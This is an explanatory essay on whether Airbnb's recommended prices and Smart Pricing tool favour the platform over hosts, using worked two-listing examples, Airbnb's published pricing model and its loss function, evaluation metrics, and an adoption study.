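# Testing whether a platform's recommended prices favour the platform over its sellers

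## Why a recommended price can favour the platform, and why it is hard to check

A commission platform is an online marketplace that connects independent sellers with buyers and keeps a share of each sale. Examples include Airbnb (where people rent out homes and rooms by the night), its competitor Vrbo, Amazon's marketplace and eBay. *The Airbnb Fee Change Lands September 15* (Ellison, 2026) describes an older arrangement in which the host (Airbnb's word for a seller) paid about 3% of each booking and the guest paid a service fee of roughly 14% to 16.5% on top. Airbnb has been replacing this with a single 15.5% fee paid by the host, and set 15 September 2026 as the date for switching the last hosts in the United States. Vrbo chose a flat 12% commission from 29 October 2026, according to *Vrbo Just Changed to a Flat 12% Commission* (Ellison, 2026).

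Many platforms also advise their sellers on price. Hosts of short-term rentals, for example, need this advice because they cannot sell a night once it has passed, demand jumps with seasons and concerts, and many of them have never priced anything before. Airbnb began suggesting nightly prices in June 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that entering each suggestion by hand was more work than hosts wanted, so in November of that year Airbnb launched Smart Pricing, an optional tool that automatically adjusts the price between a minimum and a maximum set by the host. According to Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?*, hosts can override it on any date or switch it off. On 30 September 2026 Airbnb (2026) announced another tool, due later that autumn, that recommends a price range and, after one tap from the host, adjusts nightly prices within it.

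The platform trains such a tool on data that only it holds, and its income depends on the resulting prices. Sellers therefore suspect that the advice serves the platform, and most often that the recommended price is too low. Some critics suspect that it is too high. The Sling's *The Antitrust Case Against Airbnb* argues that a pricing tool shared by competing hosts holds prices up, and mentions hosts who complain that Smart Pricing stays at the top of their range. (Its author has worked as an economic expert for plaintiffs in two cases about data sharing in the meat industry.) Both suspicions have sound economic arguments behind them, which is a large part of why the question is difficult.

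### Three benchmarks

A price is only too low in relation to some aim, and three different aims are in play.

The seller's profit-maximising price leaves the seller the most money after costs. For a host who charges p for a night, D is the probability that a guest books at that price. The marginal cost, c, is what one more booked night costs the host in cleaning, laundry, wear, and the value of the host's time. The profit-maximising price is the p that makes (p − c) × D as large as possible.

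The price that maximises one listing's revenue makes p × D as large as possible. The cost has dropped out.

Maximising revenue across the whole platform means choosing all the prices together so that the sum of p × D over every listing is as high as possible. Unlike the calculation for a single listing, this one counts the bookings that a cheap listing takes from its neighbours.

Underpricing here means recommending a price below the one that would maximise the seller's own profit, given what rivals charge. Rivals' prices matter because a host's best price rises when nearby hosts charge more.

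Huang (2021), in *Tweaking the pricing algorithm*, gives a simple example of how revenue and profit can favour different prices. A room that rents for three nights a week at $150 brings in $450, and the same room at $200 for two nights brings in $400. A platform that takes a percentage of revenue earns more at $150. The host may prefer $200, which means one less guest to clean up after. The host is better off at $200 if a night of hosting costs more than $50, including the hassle, and better off at $150 if it costs less, such as $37. Checking whether the lower price favours the platform over the host therefore requires a rough estimate of the host's costs.

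A percentage fee on its own creates no conflict over price. A host who has no costs and keeps 84.5% of revenue wants the largest possible revenue, as the platform does. The fee matters because it magnifies any costs the host has. *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design* (Hickok, 2024) shows this algebraically. If a seller keeps a fraction φ of the price p and has a cost of c per sale, profit on each sale is φp − c, and the seller's most profitable price is the same as for a seller who pays no fee and has a cost of c/φ. At a fee of 15.5%, a cost of $37 therefore acts like a cost of about $43.80.

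### Two forces that pull in opposite directions

The platform prefers a lower price than the host does because it doesn't bear the host's costs, such as cleaning. At the price that maximises a listing's revenue, a 1% cut brings in roughly 1% more bookings, so revenue stays about the same. The cut makes no difference to the platform, but the host has to work more nights for the same money. A host who incurs a cost for each booking will therefore always prefer a higher price. Buyers are more price-sensitive at that price, so revenue is lower, but the host saves some expense on each lost booking.

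The platform also earns commission from neighbouring listings, which raises the price it prefers. Suppose a host lowers the price and wins a guest who would otherwise have booked a neighbour's flat. The host gains a booking, but the platform swaps one commission for a slightly smaller one. Economists call this cannibalisation. Wahi (2026), in *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model*, makes the same point: if one listing gets the reservation and another down the road sits empty, the platform's total hardly changes. (Wahi writes for a site owned by PriceLabs, which sells competing pricing software to hosts.) A platform that sets all the prices together will keep its sellers from undercutting each other, much as a hotel chain avoids a price war between two of its own hotels.

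*Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (Hanazawa, 2025) uses this distinction to study Airbnb in Tokyo. In the baseline, Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool maximises the revenue of the host who uses it. In the alternative, which Hanazawa calls self-preferencing, Airbnb uses the tool to maximise its total commission. Room prices rise in this case, although the term might suggest that the platform squeezes hosts by keeping prices low.

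### An example with two listings

Take two identical flats in one neighbourhood. The probability that a guest books a given flat on a given night is

1 − p/200 + r/600,

where p is the flat's own price and r is the price of the other flat. Raising the price by $6 lowers the flat's booking probability by three percentage points and raises the neighbour's by one. In other words, a third of the lost guests go next door and the rest leave the platform, perhaps for a hotel. A booked night costs the host $37, the median that Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, estimated for San Francisco. The example ignores commission.

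A tool could maximise each listing's revenue separately. One flat's revenue is p × (1 − p/200 + r/600), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = 100 + r/6. The same rule holds for the other flat, and both rules hold at once only when both prices are $120.

Hosts who price for themselves instead maximise (p − 37) × (1 − p/200 + r/600). Each host's best price becomes p = 118.5 + r/6, and the two hosts settle at $142.20.

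A tool that maximises total revenue moves both prices together. When p equals r, the booking probability is 1 − p/300, so expected revenue is p × (1 − p/300), which is highest at $150.

| How the two prices come about | Price | Booking probability | Expected revenue per listing per night | Expected host profit per listing per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool maximises each listing's revenue separately | $120 | 60% | $72.0 | $49.8 |
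| Each host maximises own profit | about $142 | 52.6% | $74.8 | $55.3 |
| Tool maximises total revenue | $150 | 50% | $75.0 | $56.5 |

Both tools use the same demand curve and neither contains an error. One recommends $22 less than the hosts would have chosen and the other $8 more. Whether a tool's price falls below or above the hosts' choice depends entirely on what the tool maximises.

The lowest price is also the worst one for the platform. At $120 the platform collects a percentage of $72, but it would have collected the same percentage of $74.8 if it had offered no tool. The two hosts have undercut each other on the platform's advice. The low recommendation in this example reduces income for both the hosts and the platform and benefits guests, so a low recommendation does not prove that the platform is helping itself.

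At $150 the positions change. The platform gains a little, both hosts gain, and guests pay for it. Yet $150 is above either host's own best price: with the neighbour at $150, a host would do slightly better at $143.50, by about 21 cents a night. Hosts acting alone would drift back down to $142. The tool holds them at $150, which is why people who worry about price-fixing worry about tools of this kind. (Two hosts who colluded without the platform would go further, to $168.50, because they would also count the cleaning they avoid. The platform would find that too high.)

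Whether the recommended price is too high or too low for hosts depends on the assumptions. If the neighbour's price had no effect on bookings, both tools would recommend $100, and hosts would want $118.50. Costs matter as much. Huang estimates that a quarter of San Francisco listings have costs above $64 a night, and two hosts with a cost of $64 would settle at about $158 by themselves, so $150 is too low for them. In this example, the same recommendation is too high for hosts with costs below $50, who might include a retired couple with time to spare, and too low for hosts with costs above $50, who might include somebody who takes an afternoon off work to change the sheets.

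A platform may have legal reasons to maximise each listing's revenue separately, even if doing so loses it money. Huang assumes that the platform will not help sellers collude, and notes that an algorithm which priced like a monopolist might violate antitrust law. The platform may also accept less revenue tonight to keep guests from going to hotels or Vrbo next year, an effect the example leaves out because it covers a single night. Wahi reports that Airbnb's finance chief, Ellie Mertz, told investors in August 2026 that in many cases "we encourage our hosts to bring their prices down", and that in other cases the company wants to make sure hosts are not missing out on money they could earn. Her remarks are consistent with an interest in keeping Airbnb affordable, but they don't show which quantity the tool maximises.

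So far the tool in the example has imposed its price. A seller can refuse a recommendation, and Hickok argues that this protects sellers more than one might expect. In Hickok's model, the platform knows how strong demand is and the seller does not. The seller works out what the recommendation reveals about demand, then picks the most profitable price. If the platform always recommended 10% too little, sellers would add the 10% back. To get lower prices on busy nights, the platform would have to give the same recommendation for busy nights and quieter ones, and prices would then fit demand badly on all of them. Hickok proves that, in the model, the loss from this poor fit always outweighs the gain. The platform does best by revealing everything it knows, even though it would like lower prices than the seller.

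This is the best theoretical argument against the sellers' suspicion, but real hosts may not meet one of its conditions. Hickok's sellers know how the platform designed its system and recalculate their own best price each time. A host who taps a button once and lets the tool run doesn't recalculate. The proof also requires demand to be linear in price. *Price Manipulation in Peer-to-Peer Markets and the Sharing Economy* (Pavlov and Berman, 2019) drops the assumption that a platform can commit itself to a design, and treats its recommendations as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Sellers then have reason to believe the advice only where total demand varies a great deal. Both models' results depend heavily on how well sellers understand the recommendations.

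### What sellers and outsiders cannot see

In practice, sellers understand little of what goes into a recommended price, starting with demand. According to Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023), the tool uses hundreds of factors, including how many people are searching in the area and how guests behave. A host sees only that the flat stayed empty on Tuesday. Perhaps nobody was looking for a room, or perhaps forty people looked at the flat and thought it too expensive. These cases call for opposite responses, and only the platform has the record of searches and lost sales needed to tell them apart. In *How Smart Pricing Works*, Airbnb presents this to hosts as an advantage, because the tool reflects factors that they could not find by comparing their page with others nearby. That is true, but without this information hosts also cannot check the recommended price.

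Airbnb's researchers doubt that a host could learn the best price by trial and error. Their 2024 paper, *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing*, points out that bookings are infrequent and give hosts little feedback on whether a price is right. In the two-flat example, with the neighbour at $120, a host's best price is $138.50, which earns about $1.70 a night more than $120 does. Bookings depend so much on luck that the host would need roughly 11,300 nights at each price to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 31 years per price, assuming nothing else in the market changes.

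The platform also has incomplete information. It cannot see what a night costs the host, so Hanazawa assumes that it maximises revenue rather than profit. Wahi adds that it cannot see the host's bookings through other websites. Underpricing is the gap between the recommended price and the host's best price, which depends on both demand and cost, and no single party knows both. The minimum price that a host enters into Smart Pricing does not solve this problem. If a host has a cost of $37 and sets the minimum at $37, the tool can still recommend $120. To rule out underpricing, the host would have to set the minimum at $138.50, which is the best price that the tool was supposed to supply.

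The tool's objective is also hard to check. Airbnb tells hosts that Smart Pricing matches prices to demand "with the goal of attracting bookings", which would describe the $120 tool and, loosely, the $150 one. Its engineers described an early version in a 2018 paper, but later versions may maximise something different. Less information is available about the autumn 2026 tool. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told investors in August that the new pricing model uses hotel prices, Airbnb prices, local events and how far ahead guests book, but Wahi found nothing published about how it turns these into a recommendation. By October, Ellison (2026), in *Airbnb Fall 2026 Product Update*, still had no account from the company of the specific signals behind a price. Even a complete list of inputs would not show what the tool maximises, because the $120 and $150 tools have identical inputs.

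Comparing listings does not solve the problem, because the model fits its parameters to each one. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing* describes homes on Airbnb as so different in location, design and amenities that each host's pricing problem is unique. If the tool recommends $120 for one flat and $150 for the flat upstairs, the cause may be a balcony, better reviews, or the limits the two hosts entered. To find a systematic bias, an investigator needs many listings and an independent way to predict what each should cost.

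The pricing tools also change, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Smart Pricing updates prices daily, and Airbnb revises the tools themselves. Airbnb (2025) scheduled improved price tips for a limited number of hosts that November and for more of them in early 2026, some months before the company announced the dynamic pricing tool. Fee changes also make it harder to compare prices over time. A host who moves from the 3% fee to the 15.5% fee and wants the same payout has to raise the listed price by about 14.8%, so anyone comparing listed prices from before and after September 2026 will find a jump unrelated to the quality of the advice. At least one host has had trouble following these changes too. In a forum thread called *Algorithm pricing problem* (2025), the host worried that Smart Pricing would ignore a coming fee change and leave listings underpriced, asked Airbnb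 whether it would update the algorithm, and got no answer from the company.

Outsiders who collect prices from Airbnb's public pages also cannot see who or what set them. Hanazawa had to guess which Tokyo hosts used Smart Pricing from the pattern of their prices. Daily changes are a clue, but rival software such as PriceLabs also changes prices daily, and an attentive host might do so by hand. Sorting errors make any difference between users and non-users harder to detect, and they can bias the comparison if the sorting rule itself depends on price.

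Platforms have a legitimate interest in keeping their pricing models secret. A model is expensive to build, and a competitor who had the code, the training data and the objective could copy it. Trade secret law protects such information only while the owner keeps it secret, so a company that discloses details to reassure its sellers gives up some of that protection. But the information platforms withhold is also what anyone would need to confirm or refute the suspicion that recommended prices favour the platform.

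The last difficulty would remain even with full access to the platform's data. Recommendations change prices, prices change bookings, and the platform trains its next model on those bookings. Suppose every host in the neighbourhood accepts $120. The records will show that flats at $120 fill 60% of their nights, but almost nothing about what happens at $142. A model trained on those records has no good evidence that hosts could charge more. If it also uses the prices of similar booked listings as a guide, it will find $120 everywhere and recommend $120 again. An auditor who compares the recommendation with the going rate will find close agreement, because the tool produced the going rate. The platform can learn how guests respond to other prices by varying some prices at random. Hosts can do this only on their own few listings, and outside researchers usually cannot do it at all.

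### Low, harmful, intended

People arguing about these tools often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the recommended price is low, that it is bad for the seller, and that the platform intended this.

To show that a recommended price is too low, one has to estimate the host's own best price, which requires knowing the host's costs and roughly how many bookings a higher price would lose. It is not enough to show that the recommendation is below the host's previous price or the neighbours' prices, because the host may have been charging too much and the neighbours may have better flats.

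Whether a tool harms a seller depends on how the seller's profit compares with what they would have earned without it. Few hosts would have found their best price unaided. In the example of the two flats, with the neighbour at $120, a host who had been asking $180 earned about $42.90 a night after costs. At the recommended $120, the host earns $49.80. The tool underprices the flat by $18.50 but still leaves the host $6.90 a night better off, before counting the time saved checking the calendar. A price can also be too high for the individual seller but good for sellers as a group, as at $150. Evidence of underpricing is therefore evidence that the advice could be better, but showing that sellers would be better off ignoring it takes a separate argument.

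Intent is even harder to establish. A platform that maximises revenue without knowing its hosts' costs will recommend a lower price than a host with costs would choose, even if nobody decided to take money from hosts. Bad estimates of demand can also produce low prices. Researchers can rarely distinguish these explanations from a deliberate choice using prices alone. More useful evidence would be the objective written into the code, an internal test that compared a tool better for hosts with one better for commission, or a record of what managers did once they learned of a gap. Public statements provide only partial evidence. Wahi quotes Chesky as saying that payments and pricing together could bring Airbnb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and also that hosts who price better will make more money. The first remark shows that the company has a motive to influence prices, and the second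 may be sincere. Both could be true of the same tool if it helps some hosts and not others.

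## What Airbnb has disclosed about how its tool chooses prices

The most detailed public account of how Smart Pricing works is *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* (Ye, Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2018), written by the engineers who built the system. They described it at KDD, a data-mining conference, after it had run for more than a year. It supplied the prices that Smart Pricing applied automatically and the "price tips" that other hosts saw in their calendars and could accept one night at a time. Airbnb has changed its tools since, so the paper describes an earlier version, but it states in mathematical terms what the engineers trained the tool to do, which Airbnb's help pages for hosts do not.

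### From a booking probability to a price

The system began with a model that estimated how likely a guest was to book a particular home on a particular night. The engineers trained a separate model for each market with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Some inputs described the home, such as its nightly price, size, reviews and past occupancy. Others described the timing (season, day of the week, days left before the night) and the local market (available homes nearby, searches, page views). Airbnb's engineering blog describes an early calendar that showed hosts a version of this estimate, with green for a high chance of a booking and red for a low one.

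With a model like this, the engineers could in principle estimate the probability of a booking at a range of prices for the same night, then choose the price at which price times probability is highest. Suppose one of the two flats from the earlier example has a 70% chance of being booked at $100, 60% at $120 and 50% at $140, with the neighbour at $120. Expected revenue is $70, $72 and $70, so the tool would recommend $120.

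Airbnb tried this and abandoned it. Ye and colleagues report that in online A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users, such methods "often fail to optimize revenue for our hosts in practice". The problem was estimating demand. Many hosts rarely change their prices, so the data contain little about how the same home would do at other prices, and no two homes are similar enough to use one as a substitute for the other. Some of the inputs also depend on price. A cheap flat has high occupancy partly because it is cheap, so a model that uses past occupancy as an input can overestimate demand for the flat at a higher price. Airbnb could not easily solve these problems by experimenting with prices, because hosts decide whether to adopt its suggestions.

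Small errors in the estimated probability of a booking can change the recommended price a lot, because expected revenue is nearly flat around its peak. If the model estimates a 53% chance of a booking at $140 when the correct figure is 50%, it calculates expected revenue of $74.20 at that price, and the recommendation rises by $20.

The failed tests provide little evidence about whether the tool favoured Airbnb or its hosts. The engineers judged the method by hosts' revenue, and since Airbnb takes a percentage, a method that lowers hosts' revenue usually lowers Airbnb's too. They also left open the possibility of trying again with a better demand curve, so later versions may not work like the one they published.

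In its place they built a second model, which starts from the host's own listed price, P, and multiplies it by a factor, V. A factor of 1.10 means a 10% increase and 0.85 a 15% cut. V depends on the estimated booking probability, q, and on a demand score for a cluster of similar listings. It also depends on two parameters that the system learned separately for each of more than four million active listings: θ₁ sets how strongly the price reacts, and θ₂ sets the point at which the tool leaves the price alone. Without the demand score and some constants that bend the curve, the rule comes to roughly

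V = 1 + θ₁ × (q − θ₂).

Suppose θ₁ is 0.5, θ₂ is 0.6, and the host asks $100. The tool suggests $110 for a night with an 80% chance of a booking, $100 at 60%, and $85 at 30%. For new listings with too little history, it uses parameters from their market or from Airbnb as a whole. Training gives the most weight to recent bookings so that the rule adjusts to seasonal changes.

The third stage, which Airbnb calls personalisation, adjusted the result for things like special events and the host's goals. Those goals are the only part of the system where the cost of hosting might have affected the price. For example, a host might prefer fewer guests at a higher price. Ye and colleagues describe this stage only in outline, so it is not clear whether it could act on such a goal.

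### What the model learned from past nights

Nobody observes the best price for a night, so Airbnb's engineers had no correct prices to train the tool on. They knew each past night's listed price and whether the night had sold, and they used these to set a range of acceptable suggestions for that night.

| What happened to a night listed at P | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A guest booked it | P | c₂ × P, where c₂ is above 1 |
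| It stayed empty | c₁ × P, where c₁ is between 0 and 1 | P |

The reasoning is that a guest who booked at $100 might have paid more, though probably not twice as much. If nobody booked at $100, a lower price might have worked, but there is no point in giving the night away. For a suggestion s, with lower bound L and upper bound U, the loss (the penalty that training tries to make small) is

max(0, L − s) + max(0, s − U).

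The loss is zero if the suggested price falls inside the range, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer bound. For example, with c₁ at 0.8 and c₂ at 1.2 (values chosen here for illustration), a suggestion of $90 has a loss of 10 if the night sold at $100, but zero if the night stayed empty at $100.

Airbnb's loss is always zero when the tool repeats the host's own price, P. *Convex Surrogate Loss Functions for Contextual Pricing with Transaction Data* (Biggs, 2026) gives the loss as a single equation, which makes this easy to check. P is the lower bound of the zero-loss range for a booked night and the upper bound for an empty one, so it is within the range in both cases, whatever the values of c₁ and c₂.

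Suggesting the price a night is already listed at is usually the only way for the model to avoid a penalty. Suppose ten nights listed at $100 look identical to the model, and six of them sold. Suggesting $95 for all ten adds 5 to the penalty for each of the six booked nights, a total of 30. Suggesting $105 adds 5 for each of the four empty nights, a total of 20. Suggesting $100 adds nothing. Any change to the price adds to the penalty unless the model can tell in advance which nights will sell.

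That is odd for a tool meant to improve on the host's price. In the simplified formula, training could reach a perfect score by setting θ₁ to zero, and the tool would then recommend each host's own price. But the real tool did suggest changes. In Tokyo, for example, its suggestions rose sharply for the cherry blossom season. Something other than the loss must therefore have kept θ₁ above zero, probably a minimum value that the engineers set in advance. If so, the typical size of a suggested change depended on their choice of that minimum at least as much as on anything the tool learned about guests.

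Once the tool has to move prices, training determines which nights' prices rise and which fall. It sets θ₂ to balance the penalties for cutting the price of nights that sold against the penalties for raising the price of nights that didn't. Neither penalty measures how many guests a higher price would drive away. For example, two flats might each have a 50% chance of a booking at $100, but at $110 the chance might fall to 48% for one and 35% for the other. At the higher price, expected revenue would rise from $50 to $52.80 for the first flat and fall to $38.50 for the second. If the two flats have similar histories at $100, the tool gives both the same suggestion.

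Biggs also points out that the loss doesn't correct for how hosts chose their past prices, which probably affects the prices it leads to. There is no general proof of how much revenue the method earns. For a simplified version, without the outer limits and with past prices spread evenly, Biggs proves only that it earns at least about 37% of the best possible revenue. Actual revenue may be higher, and Biggs accepts that Airbnb's method has performed well in practice.

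Nothing in the loss explicitly favours Airbnb. Its commission doesn't appear, and the loss penalises a suggestion a dollar below a booked price as much as one a dollar above the price of an unsold night. But the loss also omits the host's costs, which pushes suggestions down. A host who spends $64 on each booked night, with a neighbour charging $120, does best by asking $152 and leaving the flat empty 56% of the time. In the training data, each of those empty nights has an upper bound of $152 and counts as a reason to suggest a lower price. The system can't distinguish this host from one who has overpriced the flat by mistake.

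### Two scores for a suggestion

To compare versions of the tool, Ye and colleagues used two scores, and both need only past bookings and listed prices.

Price decrease recall is the share of unbooked nights for which the tool suggested less than the listed price. If five nights stayed empty and the tool had suggested a lower price for three of them, recall is 0.6. Airbnb treats a higher figure as better, since a lower price might have filled the night.

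Booking regret is the median shortfall across the nights that sold. A night's shortfall is the percentage by which the suggested price fell below the price the guest paid, or zero if the suggestion was the same or higher. If the shortfalls on five booked nights were 14%, 5%, 6%, 0% and 0%, booking regret is 5%. A lower figure is better. By these measures the new model mostly beat a tool that set prices directly from the demand curve, though on one dataset its booking regret was no better.

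Price decrease recall and booking regret are each useless without the other. *Revenue Maximization of Airbnb Marketplace Using Search Results* (Wen, Vahabi and Grbovic, 2019) tested this with a deliberately unrealistic tool that recommended a price of zero for everything. The tool had a perfect price decrease recall of 1.00, but its booking regret was 100%.

Even together, the two measures can miss a lot. Price decrease recall counts a cut of $1 the same as a cut of $60. It also treats every empty night as one that should have been cheaper, when the right price for most homes leaves some nights unsold. The earlier host with costs of $37, for example, does best at $138.50, with the flat empty on 49% of nights. A tool that recommended exactly $138.50 would score zero on price decrease recall. One that recommended $137.50 every night would score a perfect 1.00, with booking regret of only 0.7%,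 though the host would hardly notice the difference between the two tools.

Using the median to calculate booking regret causes a more serious problem. Suppose five nights sold at $100 each, and the tool had suggested $100 for three of them, $50 for the fourth and $40 for the fifth. The shortfalls are 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 60%, so the median is zero, although the average is 22%. A tool could recommend half price for almost half of all booked nights and still have a booking regret of zero. If those nights belong mostly to one kind of host, such as people with unusual homes that the model prices badly, the score will not show it.

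Booking regret can also make a tool look worse than it is, because it measures how far a suggestion falls below a price a guest once accepted, not whether the suggestion harms the host. The host in the earlier example was better off after dropping from $180 to the recommended $120, but whenever a guest did book at $180, the suggestion would count as a shortfall of a third.

Regret measures even less for hosts who let Smart Pricing run. Their nights sell at the price the tool set, so the tool's regret on those nights is zero by construction. A new version can be scored against bookings made under the old one, but if both versions underprice by 20%, the regret is again zero.

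### Did the published model push prices down?

Wen and colleagues also give some evidence on the direction of the tool's errors, but it comes from a different business, Airbnb Experiences, where hosts sell activities such as walking tours and cookery classes. Jiawei Wen, then at Pennsylvania State University, worked with two Airbnb employees. They rebuilt the model from the 2018 paper as a baseline for their own and ran both on records of past searches.

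The rebuilt model tended to lower prices. Across 25 markets, its booking regret was 13% in one test and 16% in the other, meaning that for the typical activity that sold, it would have suggested about a seventh less than the buyer paid. In the one New York search that the paper prints in detail, the model lowered eight of the eleven prices shown, including a bookshop tour that it cut from $20 to about $7. It was also erratic, raising the price of a sailing trip from $80 to $164.

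This is the closest thing to a published measurement of underpricing by Airbnb's own method, but it deserves some caution. Experiences can take several customers at once, unlike a flat, and their prices change little, so the researchers had to learn the parameters for whole categories in a city instead of for each listing. They also wanted to show that their own model was better, and had no particular reason to make the old one perform well. The result shows that the published design can err towards low prices on data that suit it badly, but not that Smart Pricing did so for homes.

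Their replacement first predicts the price at which each activity will sell, and uses that as an estimate of what the activity is worth to a customer. It then chooses the prices for the top 20 results of a search together. It assumes that the customer picks whichever activity offers the most value above its price, or buys nothing, and looks for the set of prices with the highest total revenue. Finally, it averages each activity's price over all the searches in which the activity appeared.

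Airbnb employees set out the objective of choosing prices together to maximise total revenue across a whole page of competing sellers, as the $150 tool did in the two-flat example. They described the purpose both as marketplace revenue and as revenue for the suppliers, but did not discuss that the two can conflict for an individual seller. In offline tests on old records, the new model had a booking regret of only about 1% and suggested fewer price cuts than the old one. The paper does not report that Airbnb put the model into use, and it concerns activities, so it is not evidence of what Smart Pricing maximised. It does show that people inside the company had considered this approach.

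### The account of the manager who led the pricing team

Carla Pellicano joined Airbnb in late 2014 to lead the team responsible for pricing and availability. Her account in Upstatement's *Launch Lessons with Carla Pellicano*, an interview on a design company's blog, is very different from what suspicious sellers imagine. Hosts were complaining about too few bookings but generally did not think their prices were the problem. Her team concluded that price was one of the strongest influences on whether a home was booked. It also concluded that hosts' price research was flawed, because they looked at similar homes in the search results for a given night, which showed only homes that nobody had booked.

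Pellicano says the team knew that hosts would ignore a tool if they thought it served Airbnb's goals instead of theirs. Hosts assumed that Airbnb wanted as many bookings as possible. She says that its goal was never "to race to the bottom", and that booking regret was there to keep the team honest. They tried to reduce it with every release. At a weekly meeting, somebody would bring a few homes that the model had priced too high or too low, and the team would work out why. (Often the photographs explained it. One flat was drab and the one across the street was not.)

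Pellicano's account is some evidence that Airbnb was not trying only to drive prices down, because the team's score, regret, gets worse whenever a suggestion undercuts a price that a guest was willing to pay. The published paper used the same score, which is consistent with her account. But she was describing her own work, years later and to a friendly interviewer, and she gives no figures for regret, so her account is better evidence of what the team was trying to do than of how well hosts fared.

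One of Pellicano's examples also shows a limit of booking regret. A host trusts the tool and sets a low minimum price. As an empty night approaches, the tool drops the price to that minimum to avoid losing the booking. The host is repeatedly booked at the minimum, burns out, and leaves the platform. Pellicano calls this a long-term harm that the team wanted to avoid. Booking regret could not detect this burden of hosting, because each night sold at exactly the price the tool recommended and so has a booking regret of zero. The team had other measures, and perhaps one of them caught the problem.

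This matters because many hosts adopted Smart Pricing. Upstatement quotes Pellicano as saying that the share of hosts with it switched on quickly reached 40%. Airbnb suggests in its guidance that the tool may suit hosts who don't regularly check similar listings or update their prices. That advice is sensible because these hosts gain the most from automation, but they are also the least likely to notice if the tool sets their prices too low.

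### From elasticities to the 2026 tools

By 2024 Airbnb was again studying how guests respond to price, the problem that had made its first attempt fail. In *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, Wu and Schmierer (2024) describe how the company measures price elasticity, the percentage change in bookings when prices change by 1%, and say that it uses the results to improve its pricing tools.

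Busy periods push up prices and bookings together, so a naive comparison could suggest that higher prices increase bookings. Wu and Schmierer, who both work at Airbnb, therefore look for price changes caused by the supply of homes. In one comparison, average prices rose by 4% in one destination and fell by 13% in the other, where the number of homes had grown by over 60% relative to demand. After accounting for the level of demand, they treat such differences in supply as a source of price changes that guests did not cause, and estimate how bookings respond.

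They feed these estimates into a logit model, a standard way of describing how people choose among competing options. In it, the elasticity for a given kind of home is

e = −α × p × (1 − s),

where p is the average price, s is the share of guests who choose that kind of home, and α measures how much guests dislike a higher price. The method assumes that the number of homes affects guests' choices only through price, which nobody can prove, so Wu and Schmierer checked their results against pricing experiments. Their estimates made guests look slightly too sensitive to price, and they scaled them down. A later experiment closely matched the corrected figures. This is much better evidence about demand than the 2018 system had, and it removes one innocent explanation for bad recommendations.

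It does not include the host's costs. Suppose a home sells at $120 a night, a booked night costs the host $37, and the elasticity of demand is −1.2. A 1% price cut then brings in 1.2% more bookings. Revenue rises by about 0.2%, but the host's profit falls by about 0.3%, because each booking now leaves the host $81.80 after costs instead of $83. For this host, a small cut raises revenue but lowers profit at any elasticity between −1 and about −1.45. Better estimates of elasticity would help a tool that maximises revenue find such cuts more reliably.

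Another feature of the model could have the opposite effect, pushing recommended prices up. To make the model manageable, Wu and Schmierer group listings by location and other attributes and use the average price of each group. Their elasticity therefore describes what happens when many similar homes change their prices at once. A host who raises the price alone also loses guests to the neighbours, so demand for a single home is more sensitive to price. In the two-flat example, at $120, a 1% increase at one flat loses 1% of its bookings, while a 1% increase at both loses only about 0.67%. A tool that used the group's elasticity without adjustment would recommend raising both prices further, up to the $150 that maximises their combined revenue. Airbnb may well adjust for this, but Wu and Schmierer do not explain how the pricing tools use the elasticities, and they do not publish any.

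They are more open about what the tools are for. Their abstract says that helping hosts set competitive prices makes stays more affordable for guests and brings hosts more bookings. Airbnb's *Review your price* (2024), an advice page for hosts that the company updated in July 2025, similarly says that a lower starting price can attract a host's first guests and reviews, and warns that hosts who charge more than similar homes nearby may lose bookings. Both statements are reasonable, especially for a new host. But the page doesn't say how many bookings a host would lose by charging more.

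Wahi describes a test from February 2026 in which Airbnb asked selected hosts to fund a 20% discount in return for a higher position in search results. Any benefit to the host would come from the higher position, so Airbnb can change a host's best price as well as recommend one. None of the models described so far takes this into account.

Airbnb's newest tools require less input from hosts. Hosts need only one tap to accept the improved price tips that Airbnb announced in October 2025, and the autumn 2026 tool also recommends the price range, which hosts set themselves under Smart Pricing. The minimum they entered gave Airbnb a rough indication of what a night was worth to them, whereas a host who accepts Airbnb's recommended range gives it no information about their costs.

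Most of the inputs that Brian Chesky listed for the AI pricing model in August 2026 have counterparts in the 2018 system, so the list doesn't show how much the new model differs from the old one. The new model could use a similar loss with better data, or it could return to maximising revenue directly, as the 2018 engineers said they might. Wahi reported that the finance chief, Ellie Mertz, spoke of encouraging hosts to lower their prices, so if many of the new recommendations are below hosts' current prices, this will be company policy and not a malfunction. Her remark doesn't show whether those hosts had been asking too much.

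To answer that question, an outsider would need to know what the 2026 model maximises, whether it prices homes one at a time or together, and how it uses the elasticities Airbnb has measured. Booking regret for different groups of hosts, instead of a single median, would also help, as would the results of any test that compared hosts' earnings after costs. Airbnb has published none of this for the new model. It could probably release the regret figures without helping competitors much to copy the tool. Earnings after costs would be harder to provide, since Airbnb would first have to ask its hosts what a night costs them.

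## Comparing hosts before and after they adopted Smart Pricing

Researchers who cannot see Airbnb's code can still compare hosts' earnings before and after the hosts turned on Smart Pricing. In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), Zhang, Mehta, Singh and colleagues did this for seven American cities. They found that adopters' average nightly price fell by 5.7% and their average daily revenue rose by 8.6%. They mainly studied how the tool affected the economic gap between Black and white hosts, but their results also bear on whether it helps hosts in general.

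### How the study worked

According to the study's web appendix, the researchers drew a random sample of 13,200 homes from the 66,424 listed in those cities in October 2015. They downloaded each home's calendar every month from November 2015, when Smart Pricing launched, to August 2017. The calendars showed whether Smart Pricing had set the price. Hanazawa, who later studied Tokyo, had to guess this. The researchers dropped homes with missing data, homes whose hosts had no usable profile photo, and homes that nobody booked. That left 9,396 homes, of which 2,118 had hosts who used Smart Pricing at some point and 7,278 had hosts who never did.

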